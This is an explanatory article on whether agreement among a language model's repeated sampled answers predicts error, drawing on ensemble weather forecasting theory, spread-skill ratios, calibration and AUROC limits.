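# Does disagreement among a language model's sampled answers predict error? Lessons from ensemble weather forecasting

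## What do weather ensembles and repeated model answers have in common?

In ensemble forecasting, forecasters run many weather forecasts for the same place and time, each from a slightly different starting state or with a slightly different version of the forecast model. The set of forecasts is called an ensemble, and each forecast is a member. Forecasters treat the outcome as fairly certain when the members stay close together and expect a larger error when they scatter. People who build systems on language models, the programs behind chatbots, often use a similar rule. They ask a model the same question several times and treat agreement among the answers as a sign that the answer is right.

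Either rule can fail. For more than thirty years, meteorologists have compared the spread of operational ensembles with the errors that followed, and they have a theory of when the two should match. Researchers have studied this relationship in language models for much less time. How much of what meteorologists have learned applies to language models depends on how similar the two kinds of ensemble are.

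### Why forecasters run many forecasts

A numerical weather forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, called the analysis, and steps the equations of motion forward. The estimate is never exact, because observations leave gaps, especially over the oceans. Toth, Kalnay and colleagues (1996) explain in *A Synoptic Evaluation of the NCEP Ensemble* that because the atmosphere is chaotic, even a perfect model that starts with a tiny error gives useless forecasts within about two weeks. By then, two runs that began almost identically differ as much as two randomly chosen states of the atmosphere.

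Two weeks is only an average, though, and Palmer (2018) explains why in *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System*. If the atmosphere's state X evolves as dX/dt = F(X), a small error δX grows according to d(δX)/dt = (dF/dX) δX. Because F is nonlinear, dF/dX depends on X, so the same small error may stay small in one weather situation and grow rapidly in another. Palmer's example is the storm of October 1987 over southern England, which the previous evening's forecast had missed. A single forecast can't show which situation it started in, but an ensemble can, because its members separate quickly when small errors grow rapidly.

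Palmer cautions that an ensemble would have shown the risk of hurricane-force gusts in 1987 only if some of its members contained the storm. A warning that the forecast was likely to have a large error would not have led anyone to expect such gusts.

Weather forecasts go wrong partly because of chaos and partly because the models are imperfect. The models cannot compute every cloud or mountain wave, so modellers approximate the combined effect of these processes. When the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) was developing its ensemble, changing only the starting state left the ensemble under-dispersed, meaning that it had less spread than the errors warranted. The problem was mild outside the tropics by day 7 and severe in the tropics by day 3. Larger starting perturbations would have corrected the spread at day 7 but made it too large in the first days. Palmer and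 a colleague, Martin Miller, instead added a random term to the approximated processes.

Toth and colleagues credit the idea of ensemble forecasting to Edward Epstein (1969) and Cecil Leith (1974). The American centre and the European centre (ECMWF) both began running ensembles operationally at the end of 1992. From March 2003, ECMWF issued a 51-member ensemble twice a day, according to *Wind and Wave Extremes over the World Oceans from Very Large Ensembles* (2014).

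### The steps of an ensemble forecast

Forecasters first make several altered copies of the analysis, each differing from it by about as much as the analysis might be wrong. There are competing methods for choosing the alterations. In an example from the training course *Introduction to Ensemble Prediction*, the alterations change the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface by 10 to 20 metres in most places and by up to 60 metres off the US west coast, where data are sparse. Forecasters then run the model from each altered copy and from the original analysis, and the run from the original is called the control.

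Forecasters summarise an ensemble by its mean, which is the average of the members, and its spread, which is their standard deviation. If five members forecast 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 °C, the mean is 10 °C and the spread is about 1.6 °C. Averaging smooths away the features on which the members disagree, so the mean has a smaller root-mean-square error, on average, than any single member.

The mean is misleading when the members fall into clusters. If half of them put a storm over the coast and half put it far out at sea, the mean position is somewhere in between, where no member has a storm. The mean also makes no sense for categories such as rain and snow, so forecasters count how many members predict each one. *Introduction to Ensemble Prediction* describes a map of the "dominant" precipitation type. If six of fifteen members predict snow, five freezing rain and four rain, the map shows snow,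 although only 40% of the members predict it. This map is the standard weather product most similar to choosing the most common of a language model's sampled answers.

Finally, forecasters compare the ensemble with what happened. If the thermometer in the example above reads 13 °C, the mean was wrong by 3 °C, nearly twice the spread. One case proves little, since a sound ensemble will sometimes miss by that much. Checking probabilities takes a large set of forecasts, often a whole season. Toth and colleagues do allow that a single case can suggest the model itself is biased, if the spread is small and every member is wrong.

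### How a language model produces several answers

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the logits into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it.

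The conversion has one adjustable setting, the temperature T. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, then

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

so the probability is proportional to exp(logit/T). Take three candidate tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 0.5 they sharpen to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and at T = 2 they flatten to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, give the limits: T = 1 leaves the model's distribution as it was, T near 0 makes the choice deterministic, and a very large T makes every token almost equally likely. Anywhere above zero, two runs of the same question may part ways, and each run is one sample.

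Voting among samples goes back to Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They had models write out their reasoning before answering, drew 40 samples per question, ignored the reasoning and kept the most frequent final answer. One of their questions was how far apart two stops are on a 60-mile bicycle trip, if the first comes after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. PaLM-540B, a Google model of the time, wrongly answered 40 when it took the most probable token at every step. Two sampled chains of reasoning reached 25, one by computing 60 − 20 − 15 and the other by placing the second stop at mile 45 and subtracting 20.

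Wang and colleagues supposed that different correct lines of reasoning reach the same answer more often than faulty ones do. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, choosing the most common sampled answer raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. They also found that accuracy was higher when more samples agreed, and suggested using agreement to estimate uncertainty. The models date from 2022 and the problems are easy for current ones, but researchers still use agreement this way.

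### Grouping by meaning and counting

Free text is harder to compare than numbers or option letters, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer to a question about the capital of France. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) put two answers in the same group if a second language model judged that each logically implied the other in the context of the question. They compared each new answer with one representative from each existing group, added it to the first group that matched, and started a new group if none did.

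The grouping makes mistakes. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), which introduced the method, checked its judgements against 300 hand-labelled generations and found them right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), two versions of the entailment method and one based on embeddings scored between 0.60 and 0.89 on several measures of agreement with human grouping, where 1 is perfect. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) turns each answer, together with its question, into a vector and groups nearby vectors instead of testing for entailment.

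Some answers are hard to group by meaning. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service answered "1 October 1998" in some samples and "1998" in others. The method of Farquhar and colleagues counted these as different answers, although for most purposes they are the same. Measured disagreement will be too high if the groups are too narrow and too low if they are too broad.

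*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "Whose servant is Launcelot Gobbo in Shakespeare?" To illustrate the whole procedure with this question, suppose that ten sampled answers are as follows (the counts are invented).

| Text of the answer | Samples | Group |
|---|---|---|
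| Shylock | 4 | Shylock |
| Shylock in Merchant of Venice | 2 | Shylock |
| Bassanio | 3 | Bassanio |
| Jessica | 1 | Jessica |

The ten samples contain four different texts but only three distinct answers, which appear six, three and one times. The majority answer is the one that the most samples give, here Shylock. The agreement share is the fraction of samples that give it, 6/10 = 0.6. If the software had compared raw text, the share would have been 0.4. Semantic entropy uses all the groups: −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten samples agreed and ln 10 ≈ 2.30 if no two agreed.

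Despite its name, a majority answer does not need more than half the samples, just as snow did not need more than half the members. Answers can also tie for first place. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reports that, with 50 samples per question, this happened in 7.5% of runs on AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers, and in 0.8% of runs on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) break ties at random.

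The number of possible answers also matters. GPQA questions have four options, so the agreement share cannot fall below 0.25, even if the model picks at random. AIME allows a thousand answers, so random picking would produce almost no agreement. An agreement share of 0.4 is therefore much weaker evidence on GPQA than on AIME. Partly for this reason, Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, treats the share as a score to test rather than as a probability.

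### Where the two match and where they do not

| Weather ensemble | Repeated answers from a language model |
|---|---|
| Member: one forecast | Sample: one answer |
| Control: the run from the unaltered analysis | One answer drawn at a temperature near zero |
| Ensemble mean, or the most frequent category (the mode) | Majority answer |
| Spread: standard deviation of the members | Disagreement: one minus the agreement share, or semantic entropy |
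| Observation | Reference answer |
| Error of the mean, in degrees or metres | Majority answer right or wrong |
| Members differ because forecasters alter the starting state and the physics | Samples differ because the software draws tokens at random |

The correspondence is loose in the last two rows. Temperatures lie on a scale, so forecast errors vary in size, and a forecaster can check whether a spread of 2 °C goes with an error of about 2 °C. Answers are categories. Bassanio is no closer to Shylock than Jessica is, so there is no way to measure how far off a wrong answer is. Even when the answers are numbers, averaging them rarely makes sense. The mean of 25 and 40 miles is 32.5, which no line of reasoning supports. The closest weather comparison for language models is therefore the forecast of a yes-or-no event, such as snow, rather than of a temperature.

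The difference in the last row probably matters more. Farquhar and colleagues drew all their samples from one model with the same wording of the question, varying only the random seed. Drawing more samples this way only gives a better estimate of the model's own output distribution at the chosen temperature. If that distribution puts 90% on a wrong answer, about 900 of 1,000 samples will agree on it. Forecasters, by contrast, scale their perturbations to the likely error in the analysis, which ties the spread to something outside the model. Rewording the question would be closer to altering the starting state, and asking several models would be closer to altering the physics. ECMWF's early ensembles were too narrow when they represented only one of these two sources of error, which is some reason to worry about an ensemble that represents neither.

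Token sampling does resemble one part of weather practice, the random term that Palmer and Miller added to the weather model's physics. Both introduce randomness as the run proceeds, and an early random token can change a chain of reasoning much as a small disturbance can change a forecast. But Palmer and Miller meant their term to represent known flaws in the weather model, and ECMWF tested its effect on the ensemble. Users of language models often just use the temperature that the developer recommends. Del and colleagues did this, using 1.0 for one of their three models and 0.6 for the other two.

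### Calibration and discrimination

Because a wrong answer has no size, tests of agreement ask about frequencies and rankings. A score is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies, so that answers with a score of 0.6 are right 60% of the time. Meteorologists call the same property reliability. A score discriminates if right answers tend to receive higher scores than wrong ones. Neither property guarantees the other, as two ways of scoring a model that gets half its questions right make clear:

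- Every answer scores 0.5: perfect calibration, no discrimination.
- Every right answer scores 0.95 and every wrong one 0.90: perfect discrimination, poor calibration.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two right answers have agreement shares of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3. The right answer scores higher in three of the four pairings of a right answer with a wrong one, so AUROC is 0.75.

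Halving every score would leave AUROC unchanged, because it depends only on the scores' order, but could completely change the calibration. Del and colleagues chose AUROC for this reason, since the agreement share moves in coarse steps that depend on the number of samples, and its numerical scale need not be meaningful. Lamb and colleagues object that earlier work on grouping by meaning looked almost only at discrimination, which leaves open whether answers scored 0.9 are right about 90% of the time. Weather forecasters face the same two questions. An ensemble with the same spread every day could match the average error exactly without showing which days' forecasts are less reliable.

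## Under what conditions should disagreement equal error?

Forecasters compute the spread from the ensemble members alone, so it may not match the error. The two match on average if the truth behaves like one more member of the ensemble. Rodwell (2016), in *Using ensemble data assimilation to diagnose flow-dependent forecast reliability*, calls an ensemble reliable when this condition holds in general. The same condition applies to sampled answers, with proportions in place of variances.

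### The equality for temperatures

Suppose that on a given day the M members and the true temperature are independent draws from one distribution with mean μ and variance σ². If x̄ is the ensemble mean and y the truth, the error is

x̄ − y = (x̄ − μ) − (y − μ)

The two brackets are independent and each averages zero, so their expected squares add. The mean of M independent draws has variance σ²/M and the truth has variance σ², which gives

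E[(x̄ − y)²] = σ²/M + σ² = σ²(1 + 1/M)

Since the spread estimates σ, the root-mean-square error of the ensemble mean should equal the spread times √((M+1)/M). Ten members with σ = 2 °C should give an error of 2.10 °C. The extra 0.10 °C arises because the mean of ten members only approximates μ. The factor is 1.22 for two members and 1.01 for fifty, so it matters mainly in small ensembles. This factor applies when the forecaster computes the variance by dividing by M − 1. Those who divide by M, as Rodwell does, multiply the variance by (M+1)/(M−1) instead.

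Over a whole season, independence is too strong an assumption, because the members and the truth all run high in warm spells. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, work with a weaker one, exchangeability, which means that reordering the truth and the members leaves their joint distribution unchanged. If someone shuffled the truth in among the members and removed the labels, no analysis of the record could pick it out. Let v be the variance of each series over the season and c the covariance between any two of them. The expected ensemble variance is then v − c, and the expected squared error of the mean is

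v/M + c(M−1)/M + v − 2c = (v − c)(1 + 1/M)

With v = 25 and c = 21, for example, temperatures vary by 5 °C over the season, but the spread is again 2 °C because the ups and downs shared by all the series cancel. Fortin and colleagues (2014) and Dirkson and Buehner each proved the equality under this assumption.

Researchers can also construct an ensemble to meet the condition. *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026) treats one member of an ECMWF ensemble as the observation and the remaining members as the forecast.

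Spread changes from day to day, so forecasters have to average it, and Fortin and colleagues pointed out that they should average variances, not standard deviations. Suppose σ is 1 °C on half the days and 3 °C on the other half. With a large, sound ensemble, the root-mean-square error over all days is √((1 + 9)/2) ≈ 2.24 °C. Averaging the variances and then taking the root gives the same 2.24 °C, but the average standard deviation is only 2 °C, which would make a sound ensemble look 11% too narrow. *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong* (2026), on river-flow forecasts, explains the general case with Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average.

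The spread-skill ratio puts all this into one number:

ratio = √((M+1)/M × average ensemble variance) / root-mean-square error of the ensemble mean

A ratio of 1 means that spread and error match. Below 1 the ensemble usually has too little spread, and above 1 too much.

### Errors that all the members share

Now suppose that every member is also 1.5 °C too warm. The differences between members do not change, so the spread is still 2 °C, but the error rises from 2.10 to √(4.4 + 2.25) ≈ 2.58 °C and the ratio falls to 0.81. A forecaster could not tell from the ratio alone whether the members were too close together or all off in the same direction. Rozet, Ohana and colleagues (2025) use the ratio to test fluid simulations in *Lost in Latent Space*, and they interpret a value below 1 as a sign of either fault.

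A forecaster who attributed the ratio of 0.81 to too little spread might widen the ensemble. Increasing the spread to 2.5 °C would bring the ratio to exactly 1, but the forecasts would still be 1.5 °C too warm on average, and the error of the ensemble mean would rise slightly, to 2.62 °C. Rodwell warns that forecasters who neglect bias risk inflating the spread in this way.

Dirkson and Buehner work out which faults can cancel. They subtract the squared error from the corrected ensemble variance and show that the expected difference is

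−(Δμ)² + Δσ² − 2ΔΣ

Here Δμ is the bias. Δσ² is the variance of a member over the whole record minus that of the truth, and ΔΣ is the covariance between two members minus the covariance between a member and the truth. Exchangeability makes all three zero, but the sum can be zero without it. In one of their simulations, the members have a variance of 4 and the truth a variance of 1, while the covariance is 3.3 between members and 1.8 between a member and the truth. The sum is then 3 − 2 × 1.5 = 0, so spread matches error exactly. Yet these members swing about twice as far from normal as the truth does. When they forecast an unusually warm day, the truth tends to be milder than most of them, and the ensemble predicts extreme heat far too often. A ratio of 1 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a reliable ensemble.

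Errors in the observations also distort the test. If the thermometer in the unbiased example has a random error of 0.5 °C, the measured error rises to 2.16 °C and the ratio falls to 0.97, even though the ensemble hasn't changed. Dirkson and Buehner's remedy is to subtract the variance of the observation error from the squared error before computing the ratio. Wrong reference answers in a question set have a similar effect, since they cause some correct answers to be counted as errors.

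### The equality for answers

Suppose a model gives answer i with probability pᵢ, and answer i is the true one with probability qᵢ. Two independent samples agree with probability Σpᵢ², and one sample is right with probability Σpᵢqᵢ. If the true answer has the same probability distribution as the samples, so that q = p, the two sums are equal, and the chance that two samples disagree equals the chance that one sample is wrong.

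Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and each answer is correct as often as the model gives it. Two samples agree with probability 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, and a single sample is right 46% of the time. The majority answer, if there are enough samples to identify it, is right 60% of the time. So the pairwise agreement rate should match the accuracy of a single sample, and the share of samples that give the majority answer should match the accuracy of the majority vote.

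For yes-or-no questions, the equality of disagreement and error is the weather formula applied to an ensemble of one. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, and p is the probability of yes, the variance is p(1 − p). Setting the ensemble size M to 1 gives an expected squared error of 2p(1 − p), which is also the chance that two samples disagree.

Small ensembles also need a correction here. In the Launcelot Gobbo example, ten samples gave one answer six times, another three times and a third once. Squaring and adding the shares gives 0.46, but that sum includes the match of each sample with itself. Of the 45 pairs of different samples, only 18 match, and this rate of 0.40 is an unbiased estimate of Σpᵢ². The agreement share also tends to be too high when there are few samples, and with one sample it is always 1.

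A language model that leans towards the wrong answer is like a weather model that runs too warm. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) gives an example with two classes. Class A is correct with probability 0.7, but the model predicts it with probability 0.2. A single prediction is right with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38, while two predictions agree with probability 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68.

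### How a fixed answer can be a draw

A probability distribution for the truth can make sense even when a question has one fixed answer, such as what the capital of France is. Each day's weather also has only one outcome, so forecasters test reliability over many forecasts.

For a language model, the condition applies to a large set of questions with similar answer distributions. Suppose that on each of 1,000 questions the model gives one answer a probability of 0.6, a second 0.3 and a third 0.1, with different answers for each question. The condition holds if the most likely answer is correct on about 600 questions, the second on about 300 and the third on about 100. One sample per question would then be correct about 460 times (360 + 90 + 10). Each question has a fixed correct answer, so the probabilities describe how often answers are correct across the whole set.

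The condition covers all the answers, not just the most common one. Suppose the first answer is still correct on 600 questions, but the correct answer never appears among the samples for the other 400. The agreement share is perfectly calibrated, since a share of 0.6 goes with 60% accuracy. But a single sample is right only 36% of the time, while two samples agree 46% of the time.

Sampling does not by itself make p equal q. Whether p is close to q for a language model depends on how its developers trained it, which a later section covers.

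### Disagreement and test error in machine learning

In machine learning, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) found roughly the same equality when two image classifiers trained on separate data disagreed with each other about as often as either was wrong. This was surprising because two classifiers that each err at a rate ε can disagree at any rate from 0, if they make identical mistakes, to 2ε. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that the match nearly held even when both networks learned from the same images and differed only in the random choices made during training.

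Their results for networks trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, were as follows.

| What differed between the two networks | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 0.336 | 0.348 |
| Training images only | 0.341 | 0.354 |
| Starting weights only | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| Order of the images only | 0.335 | 0.302 |

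Networks that shared their training images disagreed somewhat less often than they erred. A meteorologist would call such an ensemble mildly under-dispersed.

Jiang and colleagues proved that disagreement equals test error, on average over training runs, if the ensemble is calibrated for every class. Their proof for two classes groups the images by the fraction q of networks that choose class 0. Within a group, two networks disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). Calibration means that a fraction q of the group's images belong to class 0. On those, a network errs with probability 1 − q, and on the rest with probability q. The error rate is therefore q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, which is also 2q(1 − q). Jiang and colleagues remark that the theorem does not depend on the source of the randomness, so it also covers two predictions drawn at random from the output probabilities of a single calibrated network,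 which is the case closest to sampling a language model twice.

Kirsch and Gal shortened the proof to a comparison of Σpᵢqᵢ with Σpᵢ². They argued that the condition is so strong that the conclusion follows almost at once, and that using it in practice is circular. Disagreement is attractive because measuring it doesn't require correct labels. But checking whether an ensemble is calibrated on new data does require them, and a user who has labels can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their paper after reading a draft of Kirsch and Gal's reply.

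Assuming that calibration carries over from old data to new data is also risky. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on that set and on CINIC-10, which adds pictures from another source. Calibration was worse on CINIC-10, and on both sets it got worse as they included images on which the networks disagreed more. Test error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, which they say the calibration measures do not explain. So disagreement can be a useful guide to error even where the theorem doesn't guarantee it, but only labelled cases can show that it is. Weather forecasters can check this more easily because they get new labels every day from the observed weather.

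### Equality on average and the ranking of cases

Disagreement can equal error on average without indicating which answers are wrong. In the 1,000-question example, the two would be exactly equal, but the AUROC of the agreement share would be 0.5 because the model's probabilities were the same on every question.

The agreement share can even rank the answers backwards. Imagine two groups of 500 questions:

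- In the first group all samples agree, and the shared answer is right on 75% of the questions. The agreement rate is 1 and the accuracy of one sample is 0.75.
- In the second, half the samples give the right answer and the others scatter over so many wrong ones that they almost never match. The agreement rate is about 0.25 and the accuracy of one sample is 0.5.

Across all questions, agreement and accuracy both average 0.625. But all the wrong majority answers are in the first group, where agreement is complete, rather than the second, where it is low, so the AUROC of the agreement share is about 0.21.

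Some cancelling of this sort occurs in practice. Jiang and colleagues note that many images have more disagreement than error, many others have less, and the differences roughly balance over the whole set. Whitaker and Loughe (1998) point out in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill* that even a weather ensemble that samples every source of error correctly need not show a high correlation between spread and error from one case to the next.

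### How weather ensembles do on the average test

*Flow-dependent reliability* (Rodwell, Richardson and colleagues, 2017) compares the ECMWF ensemble's spread with its error, using annual averages for 1996, 2005 and 2014 of the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface over the northern hemisphere. In 1996, spread roughly matched error only up to day 2, and forecasters achieved that by choosing perturbations to the starting conditions that would grow fast. By 2014, the error was smaller at every range and the spread was much closer to it. Rodwell and colleagues attribute the improvement to better observations, a better weather model, and more realistic estimates of the uncertainty in both, which let ECMWF weaken the artificial perturbations. Widening the ensemble would have been an easier way to close the gap, but it would not have made the forecasts more accurate.

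Several machine-learned weather models now come close to a ratio of 1. *FourCastNet 3* (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reports ratios approaching 1 for a 50-member ensemble, with slightly too much spread in the first 24 hours and too little for a while afterward. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (Almeida, Otero and colleagues, 2026) adds two sources of randomness to a model that forecasts directly from raw observations. The model's ratio was 1.03 at day 1, 0.95 at day 5 and 0.93 at day 10. The same paper reports a ratio of 1.24 at day 1 for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and values just above 1 later.

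The ratio doesn't measure how good a forecast is, though. Almeida and colleagues' ensemble was 71% worse than ECMWF's at day 1 on a standard score for the whole forecast distribution, despite having the better ratio. Its spread was also much too small at the start of the forecast, when the ratio was only 0.60.

Some learned models do worse. The rain forecasts in *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* (2026), which extrapolate radar images a short time ahead, have a spread-to-error ratio of about 0.43 at all ranges, so their errors are more than twice their spread. The paper describes too little spread as common in forecasts of this type.

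An ensemble can also have a good overall ratio but fail in particular kinds of weather. In *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) tested three leading models, GenCast, AIFS-ENS and NeuralGCM, on temperature and rain from 2022 to 2024. In most cases, the truth fell too rarely inside the range that should contain it 90% of the time. Every model did worse on days when the truth was in the top 5% for the place and date. Part of this second result would occur even with a sound ensemble, because picking days by their extreme outcomes favours those on which the truth landed high in the ensemble.

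Rodwell's test avoids the problem by choosing days by their starting state. He took 54 forecasts that began with a trough over the Rocky Mountains and unstable air ahead of it, a pattern that produces large thunderstorm systems and often precedes poor forecasts for Europe. Near western Europe at day 5, the squared error was over 15% larger than in about 1,000 other forecasts, while the ensemble variance was slightly smaller. The shortfall in variance there was not statistically significant. A check at about 12 hours against winds measured by aircraft around the Great Lakes gave a clearer result. After Rodwell allowed for bias and observation error, the part of the squared error that the ensemble variance did not account for was about twice that variance.

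## How well can spread predict the error of a single case?

An ensemble's spread gives only a rough idea of tomorrow's error, even if the spread is right every day. Suppose a large, sound ensemble has a spread of 2 °C. If errors follow a normal distribution, half the forecasts with this spread will be wrong by less than 1.35 °C, but one in twenty will be wrong by more than 3.9 °C. Spread estimates the expected error, not the error in an individual case, according to the Glossary of Meteorology's entry *Spread skill correlation*.

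Spread also can't reliably predict which of two days will have the larger error. If the spread is 1 °C on one day and 2 °C on another, the day with the smaller spread will have the larger error about 30% of the time. With spreads of 1 °C and 3 °C, this still happens about 20% of the time.

Forecasters have traditionally tested spread by correlating it with the size of the error over many days. To interpret that correlation, they need to know how high it would be for a perfect ensemble.

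### The highest correlation a perfect ensemble can reach

Houtekamer (1993) used a small statistical model to work out how well spread can predict error, and Grimit and Mass describe it in *Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty*. In the model, the logarithm of the spread σ varies from day to day, following a normal distribution with standard deviation β. The error of the ensemble mean is σz, where z is a new draw each day from a standard normal distribution. The ensemble is perfect in the sense that each day's σ is exactly the standard deviation of that day's possible errors.

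The average of |z| is √(2/π), about 0.80, and the average of z² is 1. Since z is independent of σ,

Cov(σ, |error|) = √(2/π) Var(σ)

Var(|error|) = E[σ²] − (2/π)(E[σ])²

The squared correlation is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances, or

ρ² = (2/π) Var(σ) / (E[σ²] − (2/π)(E[σ])²)

If the median spread is 1, then (E[σ])² = exp(β²) and E[σ²] = exp(2β²). Substituting these and dividing top and bottom by exp(2β²) gives

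ρ² = (2/π)(1 − exp(−β²)) / (1 − (2/π) exp(−β²))

| β | Spread on about two-thirds of days, relative to the median | Correlation for a perfect ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 to 1.11 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 to 1.35 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 to 1.65 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.41 to 2.46 | 0.70 |
| Unlimited | Any | 0.80 |

According to Grimit and Mass, β is typically between 0.3 and 0.5 in real ensembles, so even a perfect ensemble would have a correlation of only 0.36 to 0.53 between spread and the size of the error. A straight-line prediction from the spread would then account for 13% to 28% of the variance in the size of the error. Correlations in published studies seldom exceed 0.6 to 0.7, and even those values would require a β of about 0.6 to 0.9 in Houtekamer's model.

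The correlation can't exceed 0.80 however much the spread varies, because the error also depends on the random factor |z|. The limit depends on how the forecaster measures error. Correlating the variance with the squared error, for example, lowers it to 1/√3, or about 0.58, so correlations from studies that use different measures are hard to compare. *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (Hopson, 2014) reviews these limits and proposes two other measures.

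### Places and days where spread is more informative

The formula implies that the correlation should be higher where the spread varies more from day to day. Whitaker and Loughe tested this on forecasts from the American centre's operational ensemble. The relationship between spread and skill was stronger in some places than in others, and the differences were related to how much the spread varied.

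The two winters of forecasts were too few to explain why the spread varied more in some places than in others. NOAA's *The relationship between spread and skill in the operational NCEP ensemble forecasts* describes a follow-up that ran a simplified five-level model of the atmosphere for 21 winters. The spread of three-day forecasts varied most over the eastern Pacific and eastern Atlantic, where slow changes in the large-scale circulation alter the jet streams. NOAA's map shades the regions where β exceeds 0.28, the value at which a perfect ensemble would have a correlation of 0.34 between spread and error.

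Whitaker and Loughe also argue that spread is most useful when it is unusually large or small. Suppose that the median spread is 2 °C and β is 0.5. On a day with the median spread, the chance of an error above 4 °C is about 5%. If the spread is 4 °C, which it reaches or exceeds on about 8% of days, the chance is 32%. If the spread is 1 °C, the chance is below 0.01%. But most days have a spread closer to the median, and on those days the spread adds little to the record of past errors. Forecasters also need a long enough record to establish which spreads are unusual at a particular place.

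### The same limit for right and wrong answers

A score for a language model's answers faces a similar limit. Let c be a perfectly calibrated confidence and m its mean, which is also the model's accuracy. Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The covariance between confidence and correctness is E[c²] − m², which is just the variance of c. The variance of correctness is m(1 − m). Their correlation is therefore

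sd(c) / √(m(1 − m))

With a mean confidence of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the correlation is 0.44.

A correlation of 0.44 would arise, for example, if the confidence were 0.9 on 500 questions and 0.5 on another 500, which gives the same mean (0.7) and standard deviation (0.2), and if it matched the accuracy exactly in both groups. The first group would then have 450 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and the second would have 250 of each. The AUROC would be 0.74, which looks mediocre, but a person who checked only the 500 less confident answers would find 250 of the 300 errors.

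A wider range of confidence allows a higher AUROC. If calibrated confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, right answers have a density of 2c and wrong ones a density of 2(1 − c). A wrong answer scores below c with probability 2c − c², so

AUROC = ∫₀¹ 2c(2c − c²) dc = 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6 ≈ 0.83

Medical statisticians know this limit from predicting who will fall ill. Cook (2007), in *Use and Misuse of the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve in Risk Prediction*, credits the figure of 0.83 to Diamond and reports that Gail and Pfeiffer showed that the maximum depends on how risk is distributed in the population. In a population where the ten-year risk of heart disease averages 10% and is 40% at the 99th percentile, a perfectly calibrated model could reach only 0.76.

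*Risk prediction for individual patients and the pitfalls of selecting an optimal prediction model* simulated perfectly calibrated scores with several distributions. Normally distributed scores had an AUROC of 0.67 and accounted for 8% of the variance in outcomes. Evenly spread scores had an AUROC of 0.83 and accounted for 33%, while scores in two groups near the extremes had an AUROC of 0.93 and accounted for 61%. The 33% matches the correlation formula, which gives a squared correlation of (1/12)/(1/4) = 1/3 for evenly spread scores.

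So a weak correlation or a modest AUROC is not by itself evidence of a bad signal. But the limit means something different for answers than for weather, because chaos makes part of tomorrow's temperature error unpredictable, whereas an answer is already right or wrong when the model gives it. Cook makes a similar distinction between predicting a future illness and diagnosing an existing one. In diagnosis, the true probabilities can all be 0 or 1, so a better test could in principle completely separate patients who have the illness from those who don't.

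There is some evidence that a model's self-reported confidence contains information that agreement lacks. With eight samples per question on GPQA Diamond, Del and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.754 for the agreement share. Averaging the agreement share with the models' self-reported confidence raised the AUROC to 0.821.

### Comparing errors within groups of similar spread

A better test than correlation is to sort the forecasts by spread, divide them into groups and compare each group's average error with its spread. Averaging removes most of the random variation in individual errors. *Probabilistic mesoscale forecast error prediction using short-range ensembles* defines a perfect relationship as one in which the ensemble variance equals the error variance in every group. An ensemble could meet this standard and still have a correlation of only 0.36 between spread and error.

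The groups need to be fairly large. If errors are normal and independent, the average squared error of n forecasts with the same spread has a standard error of √(2/n) times its true value, which is 20% for 50 forecasts and about 4.5% for 1,000. Successive days of one forecast are not independent, so more of them are needed for the same precision.

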